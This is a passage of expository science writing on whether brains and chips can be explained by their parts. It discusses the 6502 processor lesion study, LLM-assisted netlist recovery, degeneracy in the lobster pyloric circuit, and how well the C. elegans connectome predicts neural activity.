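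Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a small team designed the chip, while evolution produced the brain. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, they vary from moment to moment, and they change their connections as they learn.

Jonas and Kording agree that generalising from chips to brains requires care, but they argue that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to study. It has one kind of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. It also gives the same response every time, and the researchers could measure and alter any part of it. This is a good answer to the points about noise and spare circuits. Redundancy makes lesions harder to interpret, so a method that struggles on a chip without spare circuits is unlikely to do better on a brain.

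It answers another of Sejnowski's objections less well, that a computer keeps its software separate from its hardware and a brain does not. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their programs, which are stored outside the processor. Jonas and Kording damaged only the processor, so they could not have found what makes the games different. By contrast, when an animal learns a new behaviour, its synapses change, and a lesion can destroy what it learned. The failure to find meaningful Donkey Kong transistors is therefore weak evidence that lesion studies can't find specialised neurons.

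The behaviours were also very limited, because the simulation was too slow for anyone to play a game in a reasonable time. Jonas and Kording studied only what happened as the games started up, so parts of the processor that matter later in a game might have done little during the recordings. A neuroscientist who recorded from an animal only while it was waking up would have a similar problem.

None of the experiments isolated a single operation, which Jonas and Kording regard as a serious limitation. They suggest making the processor repeat one piece of arithmetic, so that researchers could use lesions to find which transistors that operation needs. Researchers could also watch a carry pass along the row of one-bit adders by comparing two sums. Adding 0 to 127 (01111111 in binary) produces no carries, while adding 1 sends a carry from one end of the number to the other. Jonas and Kording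 chose not to run custom programs because neuroscientists can't run them on an animal, although a well-designed task can come closer to that than a video game does.

Jonas and Kording also did not try every method that neuroscientists had, as Medical Xpress (2017) notes. They describe their tools as "classic" ones that graduate students learn, and say they were testing the naive use of them. Good neuroscience experiments often add a second test, as Chang and Tsao did when they checked a surprising prediction of their formula for face cells. The tuned transistors would probably have failed a comparable test, because forcing one on or off should not make the pixels brighter or darker as its tuning suggests.

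### Recovering a design from its wiring

Engineers have developed their own methods for taking chips apart, which they may use to check for hidden malicious circuits or to steal a design. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 publications on this work. Once engineers have a list of a chip's gates and connections, called a netlist, they divide the gates into groups and work out what each group does. They then try to reconstruct the procedure the groups carry out together and to understand what it is for.

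Many methods for the first step assume that gates connect more densely within a module than between modules, as Simon's account of nearly decomposable systems would suggest. Others group gates that share a control signal. Engineers can identify a group by comparing it with a library of known circuits and then proving mathematically that it behaves identically to one of them. They also look for telltale structures such as carry chains, the paths along which an adder passes its carries. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023), which presents a tool for finding operations in reprogrammable chips, stresses the value of these chains.

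Language models have recently made this much easier. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) first removed every meaningful name from their netlists. For each bit of memory, they traced all the gates that help determine its next value. They then grouped the bits that seemed to belong together, for example because the same signal controlled them, and gave each group to a separate language model to rewrite as a short, readable description. A program accepted each description only if it could prove that the description matched the gates.

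A three-bit counter shows why the grouping matters. At each step, the lowest bit flips, the middle bit flips if the lowest was 1, and the highest flips if both of the others were 1. These rules seem unrelated to someone who looks at each bit separately, but someone who looks at all three together can replace them with "add one".

To tell a real simplification from a copy of the gates, Efe and colleagues measured how many of the basic logical operations had disappeared:

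R = 1 − (operations in the description ÷ operations in the netlist)

A description with 100 such operations for a netlist with 500 has an R of 80%. A recovery counted as successful if the description was provably equivalent and R was above 60%. The main test covered 21 pairings of a language model with a circuit, and the method succeeded at least once in 17 of them. When the models were given the whole netlist at once, they succeeded in 6. On five circuits not used to develop the method, the gap between the two approaches was much smaller for the stronger models, which often recovered a design from the whole netlist.

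Efe and colleagues also compared different ways of dividing two of the circuits. General-purpose algorithms that look for densely connected clusters never led to a successful recovery, even when the pieces were about the same size as the groups that worked. Dividing the circuit around each bit of memory separately also failed on the one circuit where they tried it. They conclude that a piece has to contain the complete logic for a set of related bits. Wiring clusters in these circuits were therefore a poor guide to functional parts, as Béna and Goodman found in small artificial networks.

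Efe and colleagues did not analyse the 6502, but one of their designs was a small processor with 1,648 gates, which the method recovered in all three runs. An earlier version of the method succeeded in one of two attempts on a circuit with 20,794 gates, based on part of an Intel processor. The models might have memorised some public designs during training, so the researchers altered one of these designs in four places. The method still recovered it in all three runs.

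All of this depended on knowing what each type of gate does. When Efe and colleagues gave the gate types in a 43-gate circuit false labels, hundreds of combinations of gate functions remained possible even after they used simulations to rule some out. The correct combination gave the shortest description of those they tested, but only by a narrow margin. Neuroscientists are closer to this situation, because a map of a brain's wiring doesn't fully specify how each neuron turns its inputs into an output.

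Even with a good netlist, work remains after the modules are found. Karadağ and colleagues report that researchers have concentrated on the early steps, and that understanding what a recovered procedure is for still depends on human experts. They also warn that many methods assume an error-free netlist, and they could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers.

### What the failure is evidence for

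The 6502 chip has separable parts. Its designers gave it registers, a decoder and an arithmetic unit, and electrical engineers learn how each works. If a method fails to find the parts of a system like this, the fault lies with the method or with how the researchers used it. The 6502 study is therefore not evidence that complex systems can't be explained by their parts, though people sometimes cite it that way.

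The same reasoning weakens some arguments about brains. Suppose a set of methods fails on every system without modules and on nine out of ten systems with them. A failure would then be only weak evidence that a system lacks modules. Jonas and Kording tested only one chip, which is too few to estimate such a rate. But they showed that a modular machine can produce strong tuning, regional rhythms and scattered lesion effects, so finding these in a brain is not evidence that the brain lacks modules.

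The study doesn't show that brains are modular either. An evolved brain could lack the kind of parts that engineers build, and the methods might work better on brains than on chips. Some of the methods have already produced findings about the brain, such as those on face patches, that held up in further tests.

The chip study does give some support to the claim that finding the parts is not enough. Jonas and Kording had every transistor and connection and could reproduce the chip's behaviour perfectly, but the data did not let anyone without the right concepts understand the chip. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that they lacked "a prior theory of which structures perform which computational roles". Jonas and Kording similarly say that just knowing that processors contain adders would have let them search for one. The language models that recovered circuits had this advantage, because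 they had already learned to write hardware designs.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats the study as a sign that neuroscientists need a formal definition of success. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* responds by trying to reverse engineer the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. In 2025 Carboncopies responded with a set of simulated brain circuits whose structures and functions are known, so that researchers can test their methods before using them on real data. If a method reliably found the parts in these circuits but found none in a real brain, that would be much better evidence that the brain has no separable parts than the failure of an untested method.

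## Have the smallest, best-studied circuits been explained?

Crabs and lobsters chew and filter food in their stomachs, using muscles controlled by a cluster of about thirty neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion. Researchers can keep the ganglion working in a dish after removing it from the animal, and can find the same types of neuron in different animals. If neuroscientists can explain any circuit by its parts, they should be able to explain this one.

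The ganglion produces two main rhythms. The slower gastric mill rhythm moves teeth inside the stomach, and the faster pyloric rhythm moves the muscles around the pylorus, where the stomach filters food. Both come from central pattern generators, which are circuits that produce a rhythm without rhythmic input.

### How the pyloric rhythm works

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) describe the core of the pyloric circuit in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*. Its pacemaker consists of one anterior burster neuron (AB) and two pyloric dilator neurons (PD). The followers are one lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and five to eight pyloric neurons (PY). Each cycle has four steps:

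1. AB fires a burst of spikes, which it can do without any input from the others. The PD neurons fire with it because electrical synapses join the three cells. An electrical synapse is a direct contact that lets current flow from one neuron into another.
2. The pacemaker neurons inhibit LP and PY, which fall silent.
3. The burst ends, the inhibition fades, and the followers rebound with bursts of their own. This happens partly because a low voltage opens channels that let positive charge into the cell. LP rebounds first.
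4. The PY neurons rebound a little later and inhibit LP, which helps to end its burst. Then AB fires again.

In recordings from 99 lobsters, the average cycle lasted about 1.5 seconds. PD fired for the first 0.58 seconds, LP started at 0.80 seconds, and PY started at 1.14 seconds.

LP starts firing before PY largely because the two receive different kinds of inhibition. AB releases glutamate, which acts and wears off quickly here, while PD releases acetylcholine, which acts more slowly. LP receives mainly the fast kind and PY mainly the slow kind, so LP can fire sooner. When Prinz and colleagues simulated circuits with this arrangement reversed, PY fired before LP in some of them.

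This account contains everything that Machamer and colleagues expect from a description of a mechanism.

### Selverston's question

Allen Selverston, who had studied this ganglion for years, argued in *Are central pattern generators understandable?* (1980) that existing techniques would probably never give a complete understanding of any but the simplest pattern generators. He thought the main obstacle was that researchers could not identify all the neurons involved. He also complained that they tended to describe a circuit in detail and then invent an explanation to fit that usually turned out to be wrong. Models had not helped much, because they relied on poor and incomplete data.

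The journal printed replies to Selverston's article, including *Neuroethological analysis of central pattern generators* (1980) and Peter Getting's *Central pattern generators can be understood*. In *Can mammalian pattern generators be understood?*, Grillner (1980) raised the same question about mammals. Selverston titled his response *Toward understanding central pattern generators*.

He also proposed in his article that researchers identify and characterise every neuron in a circuit, work out which ones connect, and then analyse how the synapses behave and interact. Researchers have since come close to completing this plan for the pyloric circuit, so that circuit is a good test of how much understanding the plan provides.

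### Nine circuits for one set of recordings

Even working out the connections was difficult. In the early 1980s, Judith Eisen and Eve Marder were studying how the AB, PD and LP neurons connect in a spiny lobster. In *Understanding Brains*, Marder (2015) recalls their "horror" at realising that nine different circuits were consistent with their recordings.

Electrical synapses caused much of the trouble. When LP fires, the voltage in AB dips. LP might inhibit AB directly, or it might inhibit only PD, whose voltage dip then spreads to AB through the electrical synapse. An electrode in AB would record a dip in both cases. This problem, in which the available data fit more than one explanation, is called non-identifiability, and it also affects attempts to explain AI models.

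Eisen and Marder settled the question by using light to kill single neurons or pairs of neurons. If LP inhibits AB directly, the dip in AB should remain after the PD neurons are killed, but if LP acts through PD, the dip should disappear. They found that LP acts through PD. As with the mouse's motor plan, the competing explanations led to different predictions, and there were few enough neurons to make the test practical.

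Marder accepts that the nine circuits might look equivalent to a first approximation, but she thinks the difference matters to anyone who wants to know how the LP neuron regulates the pacemaker's bursts.

### Twenty million model circuits

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but each connection also has a strength, and each neuron contains several kinds of ion channel in different amounts. Researchers measure both as conductances, which describe how easily current flows. By 2004 they knew that a conductance in the same identified neuron could differ severalfold between animals. Prinz and colleagues wanted to know how precise these values have to be in a working circuit.

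They built a simplified model with three neurons, one standing for AB and PD together, one for LP and one for all the PY cells, and seven synapses between them. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from 0 (no effect) to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to overwhelm the receiving neuron. The number of possible circuits was

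5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000

and they simulated all of them, which took several months.

About 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues compared these with the 99 lobsters on 15 measurements, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. Of all the circuits, 2.2% (452,516) fell within the lobsters' range on every measurement. These realistic circuits included all 150 combinations of the model neurons, and across them six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum.

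The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the realistic circuits. It is weak in real animals too. PY usually starts while LP is still firing, and strong inhibition from LP would presumably prevent that.

Most of the synapses still varied over the full range when Prinz and colleagues applied a much stricter standard. They picked one realistic circuit with a medium-length cycle, looked for others that came within 10% of it on all 15 measurements, and found a group of 633.

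The 2.2% figure depends on which values they chose to test, so it doesn't measure how much real circuits can vary. But the variety also appears outside their model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of pyloric-like circuits with very similar rhythms, in which seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

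Prinz and colleagues had also selected their model neurons from a database of almost 1.7 million, choosing ones that behaved like real neurons. Every pacemaker could burst on its own, and every follower rebounded after inhibition. So although the realistic circuits have very different conductances, they share a basic mechanism.

### Why an average circuit may not work

Degeneracy is the biologists' term for different structures or parameter settings that produce the same output. Imagine a circuit with just two conductances, a and b, whose output is a × b. One animal has a = 2 and b = 6, and another has a = 6 and b = 2, so both have an output of 12. A researcher who averages the two animals gets a = 4 and b = 4, which gives an output of 16. Now suppose a drug adds 2 to a:

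| Circuit | a | b | Output | Output with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First animal | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Second animal | 6 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Average of the two | 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 |

The drug doubles the first circuit's output but raises the second's by only a third. Averaging the two results gives 20, which is wrong for both animals.

Jorge Golowasch and colleagues had found the same problem in a more realistic model in their 2002 paper, *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model*. They collected many versions of a model neuron that each fired one spike per burst. When they built a neuron from the group's average conductances, it fired three spikes per burst.

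Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, thinks that neuroscientists risk this kind of mistake whenever they pool results from different animals. One of his examples is an experiment that blocks a potassium current to find out what it does. Three of the five LP neurons that Prinz and colleagues used have this current and two don't. Blocking it in LP might therefore change the rhythm in some circuits and do nothing in others. Averaging the results would suggest that the current has a modest effect in every animal.

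Even in a degenerate circuit, only some combinations of conductances work. In the two-conductance circuit, a can have any positive value, but b must then be 12/a. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) found a similar constraint in the pyloric circuit. They trained an artificial neural network to estimate which settings of the model would reproduce a recording from a crab. The model had 31 conductances, eight in each of the three neurons and one for each of the seven synapses.

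Two very different settings reproduced the pyloric rhythm, and Gonçalves and colleagues found a path between them along which the rhythm hardly changed. Similarly, the toy circuit can move from (2, 6) to (6, 2) through (3, 4) and (4, 3) with its output fixed at 12. Moving off the path in certain directions quickly destroyed the rhythm. The pyloric circuit also rarely worked when the team drew each conductance independently from its own range of suitable values, just as choosing a = 6 and b = 6 would give the toy circuit an output of 36 instead of 12.

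They also checked which conductances could compensate for changes in others. Compensation was strong within neurons and mostly weak between them. If neurons are the right parts, this is roughly what Simon's idea of near-decomposability predicts.

### Heat and other disturbances

Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions may behave differently when conditions change. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, note that pyloric circuits from different animals "crash" in different ways at extreme temperatures. Bernard adds that the rhythm stays stable in some animals as the temperature rises but not in others. Degeneracy could explain these differences, because heat alters many conductances at once and the effect of each change depends on the values of the others.

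Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, combined recordings from 426 crabs. Some of the circuits were in normal conditions, and others were subjected to heat, a change in acidity or the loss of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave. The researchers cut the recordings into 94,844 stretches of 20 seconds and used an algorithm to place stretches with similar firing in LP and PD close together on a map.

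About 57% of the stretches showed the regular rhythm. In others, LP skipped some cycles or fell silent, or both types of neuron fired irregularly. These failures tended to form separate clusters, which suggests the circuit breaks down in a limited number of recognisable ways. A different mapping algorithm gave a broadly similar arrangement, so the clusters probably aren't just a product of the method.

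A disturbance can also expose differences that normal activity hides. In the toy circuit, adding 2 to a raises the output by 2 × b. A rise of 12 means b was 6, and a rise of 4 means b was 2, so a researcher could work out b without measuring it.

Onasch and Gjorgjieva applied this idea to 7,690 model circuits, each with two neurons that inhibit each other and take turns firing. They raised and lowered the neurons' conductances and measured how far the timing shifted. Certain combinations of conductances predicted how a circuit would respond to a particular change, even when the others were unknown. If that holds in real circuits, researchers may be able to predict some responses without measuring everything.

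A wiring diagram would still leave out much of what researchers need to explain these circuits. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 pyloric models that had different parameters but similar outputs. Changing the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changing the neurons' own channels, which do not appear in a wiring diagram. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation* used a computer to link pairs of real crab neurons through artificial synapses. It reports that how well such a circuit withstands a disturbance depends on which mechanism produces its rhythm.

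### Neurons that change rhythm

Neuromodulators can also change which neurons take part in a rhythm. The lateral posterior gastric neuron (LPG) has electrical synapses with AB and PD and normally fires when PD does. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* reports that when the neuromodulator Gly¹-SIFamide acts on the ganglion, LPG becomes more excitable, rebounds more strongly from inhibition and can fire for longer. It then starts to produce its own slow bursts in time with the gastric mill rhythm, even though AB and PD still pull its voltage down in every pyloric cycle.

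LPG now takes part in both rhythms and helps to coordinate them. The pyloric rhythm speeds up during LPG's slow bursts, but it no longer did so after the researchers killed the LPG neurons with light. LPG can change its role in this way without any synapse appearing or disappearing, so a wiring diagram would look the same before and after the change.

The pyloric rhythm also depends on neuromodulators. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues show that the rhythm can become irregular after researchers cut the nerve that carries these chemicals into the ganglion. The usual four-step explanation therefore assumes a certain chemical environment as well as certain connections.

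A neuron can also switch rhythms because the strengths of its synapses change. In 2013 Gabrielle Gutierrez, Timothy O'Leary and Marder modelled a circuit of five neurons, loosely based on the crab's ganglion, in which a fast and a slow oscillator compete for a "hub neuron". *The Art of Grid Fields* identifies the hub as a pyloric neuron called IC. Marder says three entirely different mechanisms could produce almost the same change in the circuit's activity.

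For example, the hub might leave the fast rhythm because its connection to the fast oscillator has weakened, or because its connection to the slow one has strengthened. An experimenter who sees only the switch can't tell which happened. Eisen and Marder were unsure of the wiring, but in the five-neuron model the wiring is known and the cause of the switch is still ambiguous.

Neuromodulators may remove some of this uncertainty. A real circuit has to work properly under several of them, whereas the model circuits had to pass only one test. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring the models to respond correctly to neuromodulators could rule out some of the realistic ones.

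### How much is left to explain?

Neuroscientists can explain well why the pyloric neurons fire in the order they do. Their explanation assigns each type of neuron a role, and these roles stay much the same from one animal to the next even though the conductances vary. Degeneracy means that no single set of parameter values describes every lobster, but the same explanation can still apply to different lobsters. The pyloric circuit is therefore poor evidence for the claim that neural systems have no separable parts.

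Predicting what a particular crab's circuit will do in warm water is a different problem, because it requires measurements from that crab that the four-step account can't replace. Explanations of other organs have the same limit. A doctor who knows how the heart's chambers and valves pump blood can't predict from that alone how much strain a particular patient's heart can take.

Even complete measurements would leave some of the difficulty. Prinz and colleagues knew every conductance in every circuit they simulated, yet for many circuits that failed to produce the pyloric rhythm, they could see no obvious reason in those values. Five of their example circuits had identical synapses but produced very different rhythms because their neurons differed. As with the 6502 chip, simulating the circuits exactly did not explain them, which supports the claim that finding the parts isn't enough.

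Selverston's worry about unidentified neurons is also much more serious in larger circuits. Even with only three types of neuron, Eisen and Marder had nine possible circuits to choose from, and they could kill the cells they needed to test. Marder expects large brains to contain many more parallel pathways, which will make the effect of a disturbance far harder to predict. She thinks complete maps of their wiring will be valuable, but mainly as a source of hypotheses to test.

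## Why has the worm's complete wiring diagram not been enough?

The crab's ganglion is only part of a nervous system. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons in its entire body. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of their connections. To make it, they cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each neuron from one picture to the next. Neuroscientists now call such a map a connectome. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, many scientists hailed this one as a blueprint for the flow of signals in the brain. Forty years later, nobody can predict a worm's behaviour from the map alone.

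### What the map made possible

The map has been most useful for suggesting which neurons to test. In 1985, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to study why a worm backs away from a touch near its head and moves forward after a touch near its tail. They followed the connections from the touch-sensitive cells to a few pairs of interneurons (neurons that link other neurons). When they killed interneurons with a laser, losing some impaired backward movement and losing others impaired forward movement.

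The 1986 map also had gaps. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a large gap in the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's belly, and criticises earlier attempts to fill it by assuming that a few neurons were typical of the rest. Researchers have since completed much more of the wiring and mapped more worms. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, Emmons (2024) divided an updated map into ten communities of neurons that correspond to broad categories of behaviour. But Emmons reports that the functions of many individual neurons are still unknown.

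### Simulated worms

If the wiring were enough, a computer model of it should behave like a worm. The OpenWorm project set out in 2011 to build such a model, and *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) described its progress. One program calculates the activity of neurons and muscles, and a second turns the muscle activity into forces on a simulated body, which bends and moves through a fluid or gel.

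In the 2018 version, however, the researchers set the activity of the neurons by hand. Signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated neurons received no feedback about the body's movements. The simulation could therefore show how a given pattern of activity moves the body, but not how the wiring produces the pattern. Sarma and colleagues had electrical measurements for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, and they planned to fill the gaps with data on related channels in other animals. They wrote that even simple crawling and swimming remained unexplained.

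Later models have gone further. In 2019 Jimin Kim, Eli Shlizerman and colleagues joined the wiring of 279 neurons to simulated muscles and a body, and produced typical worm movements. *From small brains to smart machines* (2026) describes a simulation that adds the worm's surroundings, so that brain, body and environment affect one another. Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a model of this type, BAAIWorm, in 2024. Its simulated worm zigzags towards a target that attracts it, as real worms do.

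*A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates the neurons that control the direction of movement, using connections from the connectome and electrical properties from recordings. With realistic input from more than a hundred other neurons, the model switches between forward and backward movement at seemingly random moments, and its activity closely resembles that of real neurons.

Lifelike movement is a fairly weak test of models of the worm's nervous system. Their builders have to choose or fit many values that nobody has measured, and a model with the wrong values may still crawl convincingly. One simulation has even joined a worm's wiring to a fly's body. Predicting how every other neuron will respond when a researcher activates one is a harder test.

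### Activating one neuron at a time

Researchers could not compare the connectome with activity across the whole brain until they could identify each neuron in a recording. In 2021 Eviatar Yemini and colleagues published a way of colouring the neurons that made this possible. They found no correlation between the wiring and the activity, and The Transmitter reports that the result divided the field. But these studies recorded spontaneous activity, in which two neurons can fire together because a third drives them both.

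Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly tested how activating one neuron affects others. They used optogenetics to activate neurons with light, in worms whose neurons also glowed more brightly when activity raised their calcium levels. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at one neuron in the head for up to half a second and recorded how the others responded. They did this in 113 worms that were awake but unable to move around.

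The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. Randi and colleagues called a pair functionally connected if activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, and 1,310 pairs (6%) passed this strict test. They used a separate test to identify pairs they could confidently call unconnected, and many pairs passed neither test.

Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected, as the wiring would suggest. Yet a large fraction of the directly wired pairs turned out to be functionally unconnected. This can happen even if every synapse works. Suppose neuron A excites C with a strength of 0.2, and also excites B with a strength of 0.5, while B inhibits C with a strength of −0.4. If effects simply multiply along a route and add up across routes, the total effect of A on C is

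0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0

The two routes cancel, so C does not respond. Without the direct synapse, the total would be −0.2, and A would inhibit a neuron that it does not touch. In a whole network of this simple kind, the total effects are

W + W² + W³ + …

where W is the table of direct connection strengths, W² covers all routes of two steps, W³ covers routes of three steps, and so on.

Randi and colleagues therefore compared their measurements with a simulation that followed every route. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses and used gene activity to judge whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response did tend to respond more strongly. But across all pairs, R², a measure of how well the predictions matched the measurements, was negative, which means that guessing the average response every time would have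 been more accurate.

The wiring diagram falls short partly because a synapse's effect is hard to judge from its appearance or from the genes the two cells express. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases another chemical. Randi and colleagues next let a computer choose the strengths and signs of the existing connections to best fit the measurements, without adding new ones. The match improved but was still poor.

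### Signals that bypass the synapses

Neurons can also communicate without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules) and other chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. No map of synapses includes these signals. To find out how much they matter, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* that disrupts the release of many of these chemicals.

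The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections than normal worms. The clearest case involved RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. Activating RID in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, although the simulation predicted none. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and rely on single points of contact that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

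Randi and colleagues then searched for other pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but could be confidently classed as unconnected in the mutants. They found 53, most of which had a suitable combination of neuropeptide and receptor. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as those between other pairs, so neuropeptides can do more than slowly adjust how excitable a neuron is. The true number of such pairs is probably higher, because the search would miss any that also communicate through synapses.

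These signals explain only part of the gap, because the wiring still predicted the mutants' responses poorly, though better than those of normal worms. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of which neurons could exchange neuropeptides, based on the genes they express and on which neuropeptides bind to which receptors. In this map, the average neuron has more potential neuropeptide partners than synaptic partners. However, a neuron with a matching receptor may not receive enough of the neuropeptide for it to have an effect.

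### Predicting activity from each map

Randi and colleagues also asked which map best predicted a worm's spontaneous activity. They first described how each functional connection transforms a signal. If ΔFⱼ is the change in the activity of the stimulated neuron j, the response of neuron i is

ΔFᵢ(t) = ∫ kᵢⱼ(s) × ΔFⱼ(t − s) ds

The function kᵢⱼ, called a kernel, gives the size and timing of j's effect on i. For example, a brief, positive kernel means that i becomes active soon after j and then quickly settles.

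They used the kernels to predict which neurons would tend to be active together, and compared these predictions with recordings from other worms. Synapse counts alone predicted the pattern poorly. The simulation based on the connectome did better, though still fairly poorly, and the kernels did best. The kernels' advantage grew when the researchers drove the simulated activity from a set of six neurons. They chose those six because driving them gave the best match, so the result looks somewhat better than it would in a fresh test. They also looked for the best set of neurons to drive in the connectome simulation, but it did best when they drove all of them.

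This seemed to show that the connectome was a poor guide to activity, until members of the same laboratory used it differently. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, fitted a model to the recordings instead of estimating its strengths from synapse counts. In its simplest form, such a model is

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + noise

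where xₜ lists the activity of every neuron at time t, uₜ is the stimulation, and B describes how the stimulation acts on the neurons. The table A holds the connection strengths. Creamer and colleagues allowed an entry in A to differ from zero only where the connectome has a synapse.

The researchers tested the model on worms they had not used to fit it. Its predictions matched the neurons' responses 92% as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. This does not mean the model was right 92% of the time, because the responses vary a good deal. The model also predicted responses between neurons with no direct synapse, by passing signals through several other neurons. It did much worse when the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept the same number of connections. Adding connections that are not in the connectome did not help.

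Andrew Leifer, who led both projects, told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". The shuffled model is good evidence that the real wiring matters, but the fitted model's success does not show that every signal it predicts travels by synapse. Such a model could reproduce the effect of a neuropeptide signal by strengthening a chain of synapses between the same two neurons. Matthew Creamer accepts that signals outside the synapses may be very important for particular pairs of neurons, and that differences between animals may hide some of these signals.

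### Modules in the wiring and in the signals

Even if the connectome cannot predict each response, it might still reveal the worm's functional parts. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* by dividing the same 188 head neurons into modules twice, first using 3,250 wired connections and then using 1,151 functional connections from the recordings. Both networks showed only whether a connection existed, not its strength.

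To find the modules, they used a stochastic block model. It treats the neurons as members of groups and assumes that the chance of a connection depends on the groups at each end:

P(i connects to j) = p(group of i, group of j)

The version that Dvali and colleagues used also allows for some neurons having many more connections than others. A computer tries many groupings and looks for the one that best accounts for the observed connections without using more groups than needed. The method can group neurons because they share partners, even if they do not connect to one another. In both networks, though, most pairs of modules had denser connections within each module than between the two.

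The wiring divided into 20 modules and the signalling into six. Dvali and colleagues compared the two divisions using the adjusted Rand score, which measures how consistently pairs of neurons that share a module in one division also share one in the other. A score of 1 means the divisions are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. The researchers found a score of 0.105, which fell almost to zero when they forced both networks to have six modules or both to have 20.

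The pharynx, the muscular tube that a worm uses to feed, was the main exception. Its 20 neurons formed one module in the wiring, and 15 of them made up most of a module in the signalling. Only two synaptic connections link the pharynx to the rest of the nervous system, so Simon's account of near-decomposability would predict this kind of division. But the pharynx exchanged many more signals with other modules than so few connections would suggest.

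One of the signalling modules contained nearly all the interneurons that control forward and backward movement, together with most of the sensory neurons that detect smells. These cells may form a pathway from smell to movement. In the wiring, the movement neurons fall mainly into two modules and most of the smell neurons into two others, so cells that do different kinds of work are separated. The signalling modules would probably be more useful to a researcher who wanted to know how a worm responds to a smell.

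Dvali and colleagues also looked for hubs, neurons that have unusually many connections and connect densely to one another. Only two neurons, AVEL and AVER, were hubs in both networks. Both help drive backward movement.

Some of the mismatch may come from the recordings. Neurons observed more often tended to have more functional connections, and calcium signals can miss inhibition. Dvali and colleagues got broadly similar results when they varied the threshold for counting a connection, but changing the threshold would not recover signals the recordings had missed altogether.

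Much of the mismatch is to be expected, because the connectome records direct contacts while the signalling map records the effects of all routes at once. Two neurons can belong to different clusters of wiring and still strongly affect each other through a third. The result therefore fits with Creamer and colleagues' finding that most signals could follow the wires. But it counts against assuming that each cluster in a wiring diagram is a functional part. Clusters were also a poor guide in the computer circuits that Efe and colleagues studied.

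### The same wiring with different cells

Creamer and colleagues needed recordings as well as a connectome. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of how many neurons a researcher has to record. They compared two simulated networks. The "teacher" stands for a real nervous system, and the "student" is a model of it. Both have the same connections, but the student starts without the teacher's cell properties, such as each neuron's gain (how strongly it responds to its input) and its bias (a constant that makes it more or less active). A standard network of this type follows the equations

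τ × dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ rⱼ + Iᵢ

rⱼ = gⱼ × φ(xⱼ + bⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the combined input that neuron i has built up, rⱼ is the firing rate of neuron j, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to i. Iᵢ is input from outside the network, τ sets how quickly the neurons react, and φ is a fixed curve that turns input into firing. The connectome supplies J, but the gains g and biases b are unknown.

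Suppose a researcher adjusts the student's gains and biases until it performs the same task as the teacher. The connectome is often still not enough to determine the activity inside the student, as Beiran explains in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. For example, take a circuit of two neurons that each receive an input of 1 and must produce a combined output of 4. If the teacher has gains of 3 and 1, a student with gains of 1 and 3 will do the task perfectly, but both of its neurons will fire at different rates from the teacher's. Prinz and colleagues found the same kind of degeneracy in their models of lobster circuits.

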